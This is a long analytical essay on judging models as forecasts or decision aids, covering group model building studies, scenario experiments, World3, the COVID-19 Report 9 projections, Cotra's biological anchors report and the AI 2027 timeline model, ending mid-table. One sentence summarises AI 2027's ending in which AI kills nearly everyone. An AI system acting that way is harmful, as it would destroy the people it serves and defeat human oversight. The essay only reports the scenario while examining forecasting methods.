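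A purpose discovered late can still be genuine. The Air Force found unrelated uses for the records it had improved for its repair program. Hodges remarks that it makes no sense to buy a radio and break it to get a doorstop, but that someone who needs a doorstop and already has a broken radio can use it. The test of that use is whether the radio holds the door. A model that forecast badly may also turn out to explain something. That would not change the fact that the forecast failed, and the modeler would have to test the explanation on evidence other than the data that suggested it.

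## Evidence on whether models serve these purposes in use

If an epidemiologist says her model will help a city choose between two studies, other people can check whether it does. Many modelers make claims of this kind, such as that building a model together helps people understand their problem, or that planners make sounder decisions when they read scenarios instead of forecasts. Researchers have tested some of these claims, though often only by asking the participants. It is harder to test whether readers distinguish projections from forecasts, and much of the evidence comes from famous models that people misread.

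### Group model building

In group model building, a facilitator guides people with a stake in a problem as they build a model of it together. The model may be a working simulation or only a diagram of what affects what. Most projects involve five to twelve people and two to four workshops. Advocates expect participants to understand the problem better, communicate better, agree on what to do and then do it.

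In their 1999 conference paper *Group Model Building*, Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom collected 81 group model building projects and recorded how the modelers had evaluated each one. Only one project had a control group, and it did not assign people to that group at random.

| How the modelers evaluated the project | Projects | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case study, based on observation | 67 | Whether the modelers saw what they hoped to see |
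| Questionnaire afterward | 12 | What participants knew before, and whether they learned as much as they think |
| Test before and after | 1 | Whether they would have learned as much without the model |
| Test before and after, with a control group | 1 | Whether the two groups differed from the start |

The reported results are mostly favorable but may be biased toward success. Of the 71 projects whose reports mention insight, 67 report that participants gained it, and 31 of the 32 that mention communication report that it improved. Organizations changed something afterward in about half of the projects on real problems. However, few people publish failures, and in more than three quarters of the projects the claims rest largely on what clients said, individually or in group discussions. Clients who have spent months on a model have a reason to call it a success, as do the consultants they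 hired.

In the two projects with objective tests, participants gained significantly in insight but did not clearly come to agree. Verburgh, working on health insurance, found that participants' views of the problem were no closer together than before. Huz and colleagues, who ran the project with the control group, found more agreement about goals but no significant increase in agreement about strategy.

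An earlier study of a ready-made simulation shows why the control group matters. Vennix found that people knew more about a system after using the simulation, but a control group taught traditionally learned about as much.

*Group model building effectiveness* (2002), the final version of the review, covers 107 cases. It calls the variety in how modelers reported and assessed them "clearly an undesirable state of affairs". The evidence had improved by the time of *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building* (Scott, Cavana and Cameron, 2016), which counts at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments. It reports some evidence that the method supports communication and consensus better than ordinary facilitation does. Nobody had compared the method with other ways of structuring a problem. Scott, Cavana and Cameron also asked for objective measures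 to supplement the surveys.

*Assessing the efficacy of a group model building workshop* (2020) compares what several community workshops produced with what participants had said in interviews beforehand. Such a comparison can show that the group's model contains connections nobody had mentioned in the interviews, but not that anyone still remembered them a month later.

Laboratory experiments have been less encouraging. In *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues divided 130 people into groups of five. Thirteen groups built a diagram with a facilitator's help, and the other thirteen worked without support. The researchers asked participants to rate the process and ran the groups' decisions through a simulation. Neither kind of group did better overall, but the facilitator's experience mattered, so some of the benefit credited to modeling may come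 from a good facilitator.

McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues later ran an experiment to try to isolate the effect of the model (*Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, 2018). Participants played department managers at a magazine, and in most conditions each had information that the others lacked. Some received only the minutes of a meeting, some drew a diagram of how the departments affected one another, and some received a finished diagram, with or without everyone else's information. Using a model had no effect on how well people understood the structure, how confident they were or how much weight they gave to the critical facts. Among those who drew the diagram, people who understood the structure better also tended to be more confident and to give the critical facts more weight, but this may only be because some participants were more attentive than others.

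These experiments are evidence against the claim that drawing a diagram is enough to improve understanding. They are weaker evidence about real projects, where the participants know the problem and have to live with the decision. Dwyer and Stave (2008), in *Group Model Building Wins*, compared two parallel real-world cases and reported "clear evidence" of the method's value. But the two cases could differ in their people, facilitators and problems, so a single comparison can't show that the method caused the difference in results.

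### Scenarios and forecasts as decision aids

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Participants explored a large set of options with one of two versions of a computer tool. According to Columbia Climate School's description of the planned research, one version presents best-estimate probabilities and the other presents alternative scenarios. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people given scenarios chose robust strategies, which performed well across the full range of uncertainties, significantly more often. This was apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

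This is better evidence of cause and effect than a case study, because the researchers varied the tool and compared the choices. Whether the effect is a benefit depends on the situation. For example, a fishery might choose between strategy A, which earns 100 in a future with an 80 percent chance and 10 in the only other one, and strategy B, which earns 70 in both. A earns 82 on average, so someone who trusts the probabilities and can survive a bad year might sensibly choose it, while someone who doubts the probabilities or would go bankrupt at 10 should prefer B. The experiment shows that scenarios lead people to choose strategies like B more often, but not that those choices are better.

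*The Forecast Trap* uses a classic fisheries example to show that a manager who picks the model with the best forecasting scores can get clearly worse results. This can happen when the scores reflect conditions like those in the data, but a good decision depends on how the fish would respond to a policy nobody has tried.

Companies have used scenarios for planning since the late 1960s, but there is little evidence on whether they help. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students. The two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) later studied four companies and found that participants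 tended to shift toward more intuitive ways of deciding, which may or may not be an improvement.

Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops for American transportation agencies, where executives and planners judged whether to build particular highways, rail lines and ports. The experts gave their recommendations before the workshop, after working through one scenario, and again after seeing how the investments fared in all the scenarios. At a state transportation department, 189 of 343 judgments changed, either in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence in it. At a port, 198 of 285 changed, but average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. By the end, experts preferred more flexible ways of investing.

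There was no control group, so some of these changes may just be second thoughts. However, the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organization, so the scenario an expert received was no evidence about which future was likelier. Experts still became more favorable to an investment that was useful in the scenario they had worked through, and less favorable to one that was not. They may have started to treat the future they had spent a morning on as the probable one, which would be a reason to worry about scenarios. Or the scenario may have reminded them of a real advantage they had overlooked, which would be a reason to use scenarios.

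### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

World3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, connects population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Meadows and her co-authors wanted to know how such a system tends to behave when growth approaches a limit. In their standard run, which assumed no major change in policy, industry grew until resources became too costly to extract, and then output, food and finally population fell during the twenty-first century. When they doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. When they made population and industrial capital stop growing early enough, there was no collapse.

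The model typically overshoots its limits, as a much smaller example can show. Suppose a lake can support 100 fishing boats. There are 50 now, the fleet grows by 20 percent a year, and owners stop buying boats only three years after the lake becomes overcrowded. The fleet passes 100 in year four and reaches 179 in year seven. If overfishing has destroyed the breeding stock by then, the lake can no longer support even 100 boats, and most of the fleet has to stop fishing. World3 likewise combines slow responses with limits that can fall when people exceed them.

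Although they disclaimed exact predictions, the authors were partly to blame for readers taking this as a forecast. They also wrote that if growth trends continued unchanged, the "most probable result" would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". That wording makes the condition easy to forget.

The Limits to Growth included a table of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing, which gave 9 years for gold and 20 for oil. Many critics later said the book had predicted that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992, but the same table gave 29 and 50 years if reserves were five times as large. A group at the University of Sussex made a better criticism in 1973, when they changed World3's assumptions and found that steady, modest progress in finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution could put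 off the collapse, perhaps indefinitely. This dispute was about what the model was for, since it concerned whether overshoot is a strong tendency of the system or a result of leaving out progress.

Later researchers compared World3 with data. Graham Turner's *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008) found that the world up to 2000 had followed the standard run fairly closely. Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) found that newer data most closely matched two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both, but only the run with doubled resources ends in a steep collapse.

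A match over this period is weak evidence for overshoot, because the runs had hardly begun to diverge. Extending the trends of 1972 would probably have matched much of the same data. Meese and Rogoff compared exchange-rate models with a random walk for this reason, and World3 needs a similarly simple baseline. But the comparisons do refute the claim that events had proved the model wrong by 2000.

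### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, compared ways of fighting the new disease in Great Britain and the United States. People usually call the paper Report 9. Its simulated people catch the virus at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The researchers assumed that each early case infects 2.4 others and that 0.9 percent of those infected die. If nobody did anything, 81 percent of the population would be infected. (The even-mixing equation for the size of an epidemic gives 88 percent at the same R₀.)

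| Policy in Great Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behavior | 510,000 |
| Isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and distancing for people over 70, for three to four months | About 250,000 |
| Isolation and quarantine throughout, with distancing for everyone and closed schools and universities whenever intensive care fills up | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The range in the last row depends on how early the government acts. The researchers' main conclusion was that the second policy would require at least eight times as many intensive care beds as Britain could provide, which left only the third. They had reached this conclusion in the previous few days, after experience in Italy and the UK doubled the estimated need for intensive care. The relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed when the researchers varied R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 or the death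 rate from 0.25 to 1 percent. So the model served mainly to compare policies, with 510,000 as the baseline.

The report describes this baseline as the "unlikely" absence of any control measures "or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Neither its summary nor *COVID-19*, Imperial College London's news article about it, gives the figure of 510,000 deaths. But the researchers did write "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", and they used "predict" throughout the report for whatever the simulation produced.

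The Covid-19 death projections assumed no mitigating measures and no change in people's own behavior, but not all journalists reported both assumptions. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) said that more than half a million people could die in Britain "with no mitigating measures at all", but left out the assumption about behavior. Healthcare Purchasing News gave both assumptions in its text, under a headline saying that the disease was predicted to infect 81 percent of Americans and kill 2.2 million.

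Later that month, Ferguson told Parliament that British deaths would probably stay below 20,000, and some people concluded that he had retracted his forecast. As The Washington Times (2020) reported, he replied that the larger figure still stood for an epidemic without countermeasures, and that the smaller one allowed for the policies Britain had since adopted. Even the fact-checkers differed in their language. The Ferret wrote that the 500,000 figure was not a prediction of how many people would die, while The Dispatch's *Did a British Scientist Retract His Prediction* referred to the report's "initial predictions". (Press coverage of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, raised the same problem five years later.)

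These examples show that some readers dropped the condition, but not how many did or whether any were ministers. To find out, someone would have to give people the report and ask how many deaths they now expected. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told a UK Parliament committee that modelers should present a range of outcomes under carefully described scenarios instead of a single prediction. His advice seems sound, though Report 9 contained dozens of scenarios and the public argument was mostly about one of them.

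### Scoring a projection that people acted on

The death toll after Britain's lockdown can't show whether the projection of 510,000 deaths without any measures was accurate. Far fewer than 510,000 people would have died under lockdown whether the true figure without measures was 510,000 or 150,000. Someone who scores the projection against the toll will count it as a failure even if the toll was lower because people heeded it. Someone who credits the whole difference to the lockdown will count any sufficiently large projection as a success.

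In principle, a forecaster can allow for people's response. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if people respond smoothly to a published figure, there is usually some figure that will come true after publication. Suppose publishing a forecast of f thousand deaths makes people careful enough that the actual number, in thousands, is

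500 − 0.8f

If the forecaster publishes a figure of 500 thousand deaths, 100 thousand people die. If she publishes 100 thousand, people relax and 420 thousand die. If she publishes 278 thousand, 278 thousand die and her forecast is right. In practice, nobody knows the 0.8 (the number of deaths prevented per death forecast) needed to find that figure. A minister deciding whether to act also needs to know how many people will die if nobody acts, which is 500 thousand, and the accurate forecast doesn't include that number.

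A better approach is to test the model on the scenario closest to what happened, as the evaluators of the COVID-19 hub did. Critics argued about a projection that nobody could check directly, but they could check Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths, because it assumed the policies Britain had adopted and the country did stay locked down that spring. About 40,000 people had died by the end of June, so the forecast was half the true number or less.

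That summer, researchers in Edinburgh reran the simulation and compared it with the actual epidemic. Imperial College London, which had an interest in the result, quoted their colleague Graeme Ackland as saying the model had "proved remarkably accurate". But to match the deaths well, the Edinburgh team had to assume that each early case infected about 3.5 people, not 2.4. Like Meese and Rogoff, they tested the model separately from its inputs, but this model did well once it had better inputs. That supports the simulation's account of how the virus spread, but it doesn't make the published figures good forecasts.

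Other countries provide only a limited test of the do-nothing scenario. AIER, an American institute that campaigned against lockdowns, argued that the Imperial team's projections for Sweden were "wildly off the mark". Sweden avoided a strict lockdown, but many Swedes stayed home anyway and the government imposed some restrictions, so Sweden did not meet the scenario's condition either. The critics still have a point, because if people always react to a deadly epidemic, no country will ever meet that condition, and an assessor can test only the figure's inputs, such as the 0.9 percent death rate.

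Another check is whether different models agree. A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated 250,000 to 470,000 deaths for an unmitigated epidemic in the UK. This makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the size of Imperial's 510,000, but two teams relying on similar early data could make the same mistake. Imperial's simulation gives 550,000 deaths with an R₀ of 2.6, so 510,000 was not the upper limit some people took it to be. Neither figure includes the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause.

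There is good evidence that officials used the model in Report 9. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had informed policy in the UK and elsewhere, and the British government tightened its measures on the day they published. It is harder to say whether the model improved the decision it was meant to inform, because we would need to know what officials would have done without it and how many people would then have died.

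## Bounding the arrival of transformative AI with biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Many readers took one number from it, a median date near 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, argued that the method was useful for bounding the date, not for picking the most likely year.

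### What a bound requires

Suppose a friend is coming to dinner from another town, and a train she can afford gets in at seven. If she is keen to come, we can expect her by seven without knowing how she will travel, because she will drive only if driving is quicker. This upper bound on her arrival time depends on the train being able to get her here. If the line is closed, we lose the bound, though she may still arrive by car at six.

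A lower bound on an arrival time requires a claim about what is necessary for the arrival. If a friend can't leave work before four and no car covers the distance in under an hour, she won't be here before five. The train timetable doesn't establish this bound, because she doesn't have to take the train.

If we are only 90 percent sure that the line is open, she could arrive later than the upper bound. We can then say only that she will probably be here by seven, and how likely that is depends mostly on the trains.

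Philosophers of climate science have examined how to bound a range without using probabilities. Gregor Betz, like Katzav, thinks scientists should report which outcomes are possible. Suppose ten climate models give between 2 and 4.5 degrees of warming for some level of emissions. If the results fit everything scientists know about the climate, they are evidence that warming in this range is possible. They don't rule out 5 degrees, because a model that nobody has built might produce it. Ruling it out takes a separate argument, for example that a climate that sensitive would have made past ice ages much colder than the geological record suggests. Betz therefore distinguishes three kinds of outcomes: those scientists have shown to be possible, those they have ruled out, and those for which they have done neither.

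Bounding when transformative AI will arrive requires an argument that some condition is sufficient or necessary for it, which a wide spread of estimates does not provide.

### From brains to a distribution over dates

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. She assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a transformative AI system would need ten times that, because systems designed by humans may be less efficient than brains.

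Running a system is much cheaper than training it. A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, also called parameters, over a great many trials. Cotra estimated that a system this large would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them. The cost of training is then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per trial × number of trials

Cotra's formula for the number of trials is more complicated, but assuming one trial per parameter gives results close to hers. If each trial lasts an hour, training takes 10¹⁶ × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³⁴ FLOP. With one-second trials it takes 3 × 10³⁰, and with year-long trials about 10³⁸. Cotra called the length of a trial the horizon and named it her biggest source of uncertainty. Predicting the next word of a text has a very short horizon, while learning to pick up new skills over several months might have a long one.

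She combined three versions of this calculation with three other anchors:

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Trials of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with trials of a year or more | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
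| Medium horizon | Trials of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Trials of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

The rest of the model estimates how much computing a project will be able to afford each year, as hardware gets cheaper, algorithms need less computing and companies spend more. The probability for a given year is roughly the combined weight of the anchors for which that amount is enough. For example, 10³⁶ FLOP would be enough for the four anchors that require the least computing, which together have about 65 percent of the weight. The real calculation is smoother because each anchor is a distribution several orders of magnitude wide. According to Karnofsky's summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, the report gives a probability of more than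 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100.

None of the anchors provides a lower bound. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes the lifetime anchor as one, but nothing implies that AI must use as much computing as a growing child's brain. Cotra's argument against the lowest figures was economic. Companies could already afford runs of 10²³ FLOP, and if that were enough for transformative AI, one of them would probably have built it. She therefore set the probability of such low requirements to zero and reduced it for anything up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

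### The evolution anchor in numbers

The evolution anchor matters most for an upper bound because it is the most expensive. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the animals alive at any moment, Cotra used nematodes, which are tiny worms. About 10²¹ of them, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, perform 10²⁵ together, slightly more than all human brains today. The total is

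10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra thought it about 90 percent likely that this much computing or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, given suitable data and environments. She pointed out that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used less computing than evolution did in one second, yet it could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Evolution was also wasteful, because nothing limited animal populations to the size needed to evolve intelligence.

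*Projecting compute trends*, by the research institute Epoch AI, projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 10²⁵·⁹ FLOP, less than the median of any anchor. Epoch AI later estimated that a few models passed 10²⁶ FLOP that year. The evolution anchor is 15 orders of magnitude higher. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 15/log₁₀(g) years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) quotes a recent growth factor of 3.6, which gives 27 years.

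The table shows how the date depends on growth. The slowdown comes from *Slowdown After 2028*, which argues that growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude per year, will fall to between a third and a quarter of its present rate.

| Assumption | Year a run reaches the evolution anchor |
|---|---|
| Computing grows 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms never improve | 2052 |
| The same, but algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020 and continue to | 2037 |
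| Computing slows down after 2028, and algorithms never improve | 2100 to 2124 |
| Computing slows down after 2028, but algorithms eventually cut the requirement to 10³⁶ FLOP, as Cotra assumed | 2073 to 2088 |

The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that growth continues for decades. Higher spending can supply only a small part of that growth. If a company raised its budget for one training run from a billion dollars to a trillion, it would gain three of the fifteen factors of ten, and hardware and algorithms would have to supply the other twelve.

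The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model adds little to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue. Alexander replied that this is only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor will hit the Earth. His reply works better for the anchors that require less compute, which may be within reach before chips stop improving. But a slowdown is much more likely than a meteor, and it could push the evolution anchor's date past 2100.

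Critics have also questioned whether 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, pointed out that the figure counts what brains computed but leaves out the world they lived in, which someone rerunning evolution would have to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists proposed corrections, which range from adding a negligible amount to raising the total to 10⁶⁰ FLOP to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Another proposed correction multiplies the original figure by up to a million, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, and evolution may need more attempts on most planets.

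Nobody would have to simulate every molecule to evolve an intelligent creature, but anyone who simplifies the environment has to claim that the simpler one is still sufficient, and the number of nematodes is not evidence that it is. One reply to Sempere was that the evolution anchor hardly matters, because nobody will ever come close to using that much compute. That is a reasonable defense of the median, but an upper bound has to hold even if every approach that needs less compute fails.

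### The dispute between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticism of the model. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training it describes, and thinks computing power is probably not the only obstacle. But the model projects that by 2060 a project could afford almost any training run anyone has imagined needing, and researchers will have had about forty years by then to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060.

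| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Probabilities he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The right-hand column bounds the probabilities a person can reasonably hold, not the date when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky is saying that someone who gives transformative AI a 5 percent chance by 2060 has misjudged the evidence, and he could be right about that even if transformative AI never arrives. He did not calculate these figures with the model. He normally equates mild surprise with a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but he lowered the figure to 50 because he thinks such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof.

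Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, attacked the report in December 2021 in an essay written partly as an imaginary dialogue. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes the passage most relevant to bounding. In it, Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound on the computing required. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the method can work at all, which he considers probably false. He suspects that a system like GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving not far beyond that level, even if it were scaled up to the size of a human brain.

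He also argued that the report gave no reason to expect a long wait, because the first method that works may need far less computing than the anchors imply.

Karnofsky largely conceded this second point. He wrote that someone who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to the anchors will find no argument in the report for changing her mind. Whether the method would work remained in dispute. Karnofsky thought that something close to existing designs probably would, given enough computing and decades of innovation. This is reasonable, but it makes the bound depend on a judgment about researchers' ingenuity that the calculation does not support.

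Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always forecast AI thirty years ahead. Karnofsky replied that several people he knew had used the same analysis to reach medians of fifteen years or less. Those medians are counterexamples to the claim that the method always yields thirty years, but they also suggest that people can use the model to reach very different dates.

Other readers valued the report for reasons that don't require a bound. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* praises it for being transparent and for letting people build their own models on it, but warns against drawing strong conclusions about dates from it alone. Karnofsky saw it chiefly as a way to persuade people who felt that transformative AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. To do that, it only has to give them a good reason to take an earlier date seriously.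 The same median can move other readers toward a later date. Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* complains that the foundation's estimates displaced sounder views and influenced funding. He treats Cotra's thirty years as typical of those estimates.

### Whether the report claimed to bound

Cotra's argument has the form of an upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, though she titled her draft as a forecast. The podcast AXRP, where she discussed the draft, also introduced it as a probabilistic model of when powerful AI might appear (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021). In the passages quoted in Karnofsky's reply, she reasons that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. Her probabilities should then be too low, since they cover only one route.

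But Cotra thought that other distortions pushed the estimates the opposite way, and concluded that the most reasonable reading was "a rough central estimate", neither particularly conservative nor particularly aggressive. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when data or regulation might cause delays, and to underestimate it in the long term. Karnofsky is right that the report contains an argument for a soft bound, but Cotra offered its median as a central estimate, not as a bound. Karnofsky himself had called the method the best available way to make a "best guess estimate".

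Cotra also asked people not to circulate the report's key graphs on social media without the argument. The median circulated anyway. Yudkowsky gave it as 2050, Alexander as 2052 in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, and Karnofsky as about 2055. Readers can fairly judge the median as a forecast. But Karnofsky had published the bounding interpretation by December 2021, before anyone could tell that the forecast was going wrong, so it would be unfair to call that interpretation an excuse for a failed forecast.

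### The median and the bound in 2026

It is too early for a forecast near 2050 to have been proved wrong, but Alexander reports that Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. He puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

He traces the problem mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year. The computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, and had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

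Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, did no better on the inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median estimates into the model, and the chance that enough computing would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to about 20 percent. When an analyst put better data, in the form of measured growth rates, into a later model by Tom Davidson that reuses the anchors, the median date moved the other way, from 2043 to 2030. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had criticized Cotra for giving inputs such as algorithmic progress a single value instead of a range, which made the model overconfident. Varying algorithmic progress over a wide range would have shown how much the forecast depended on it.

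Cotra judged how machines compare with brains partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph noted that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. They are therefore weak evidence about what the algorithms of 2020 could do.

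The mistake about algorithms undermines the median but not the upper bound, because faster progress makes every anchor affordable sooner. Yudkowsky's suspicion that larger models would soon stop improving also looks weaker. Alexander finds that AI has kept improving fairly predictably with more computing, without the change of paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. Since 2024, however, developers have also made gains by letting systems compute for longer before they answer. This record is evidence that more computing can improve AI a great deal, but not that it can produce transformative AI. Yudkowsky has not clearly lost the argument about dates, since he expected AI sooner than Cotra did, though a reply to his 2025 post doubts that her timelines aged worse than his.

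Karnofsky's limit on the early side has held up less well. In 2021 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 percent, but anyone whose median forecast is now 2030 does exactly that. Transformative AI may still not arrive by 2036, but Karnofsky identified no requirement for it that would be unmet until then, so his limit was only a judgment that the case for an early date was weak.

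### What could count against a soft bound

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, that will count against Cotra's median but not against any claim that it will arrive by 2100. Its absence in 2100, 74 years from now, wouldn't settle much either. Karnofsky gave a one in three chance that it won't arrive by then, while a skeptic who thinks arrival by then is only 10 percent likely gives a nine in ten chance that it won't. Its absence would therefore favor the skeptic by 2.7 to 1.

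Testing the claims that support the bound is more practical. One is that computing will keep growing. If the largest training run in 2040 still uses less than 10³⁰ FLOP, growth will have followed the slow path in the table, and reaching the evolution anchor this century will depend on better algorithms.

The other claim, that enough computing suffices, can be tested one anchor at a time. Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and has moved on to tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training trial, not of the tasks a trained system can do. Even after algorithms had tripled in efficiency every year for five years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was about 400 times too small to reach the short-horizon anchor's median. At the recent rate of growth, a run would reach that median in 2027 or 2028.

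If no transformative AI followed, we could roughly rule out the two anchors that require the least compute. Cotra's weight on "none of these" would then rise from 10 percent to 10 out of the remaining 75, or 13 percent. At the same rate, we could find out around 2032 whether the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP is enough. If it weren't, the weight would rise to 10 out of 35, or 29 percent. The upper bound would therefore be noticeably weaker decades before 2100.

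A defender could still say that the failed runs used the wrong data or environment, because Cotra's 90 percent assumed suitable ones. The bound is therefore testable only if someone specifies before a run what data and environment would count as suitable.

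## The AI 2027 timeline model as forecast and as public reasoning

Cotra had to guess how much computing transformative AI would need, because in 2020 no test measured how close AI systems were to doing a researcher's job. Five years later, forecasters had a measured trend to extrapolate. In April 2025, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and far surpasses humans at every mental task by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks.

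The AI 2027 scenario came with a timeline model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, that estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. Such a system would make an AI company as productive as if each of its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, collects software tasks and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do each one. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate by task length, since systems usually fail more often on longer tasks. A system's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate. An 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes means the system succeeds about 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, however long the system itself takes.

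In METR's January 2026 table, the 50 percent horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A later correction to METR's method lowered some recent figures by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

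The time horizon is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with Lifland, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that METR's human times come from people who succeeded. If only one programmer in 10,000 can do a task, but she finishes in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. METR's tasks also tend to have clear instructions and automatic checks, which much real work lacks. A forecaster therefore has to judge how long a horizon on these tasks would show that an AI could replace a company's programmers.

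### From a time horizon to a date

The simpler of the model's two versions starts from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and estimates when that horizon will reach a threshold for a superhuman coder. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of working time (about 20,000 hours), and Jurkovic set it at a month and a half (about 250 hours).

Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and another 45 percent to faster, "superexponential" growth. The remaining 10 percent went to slower growth. In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

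4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total time for n doublings never exceeds 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however large n gets, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings, so a superhuman coder arrives after 45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3), or about 37 months. The table compares this with other starting points and thresholds, before the model's other adjustments.

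| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
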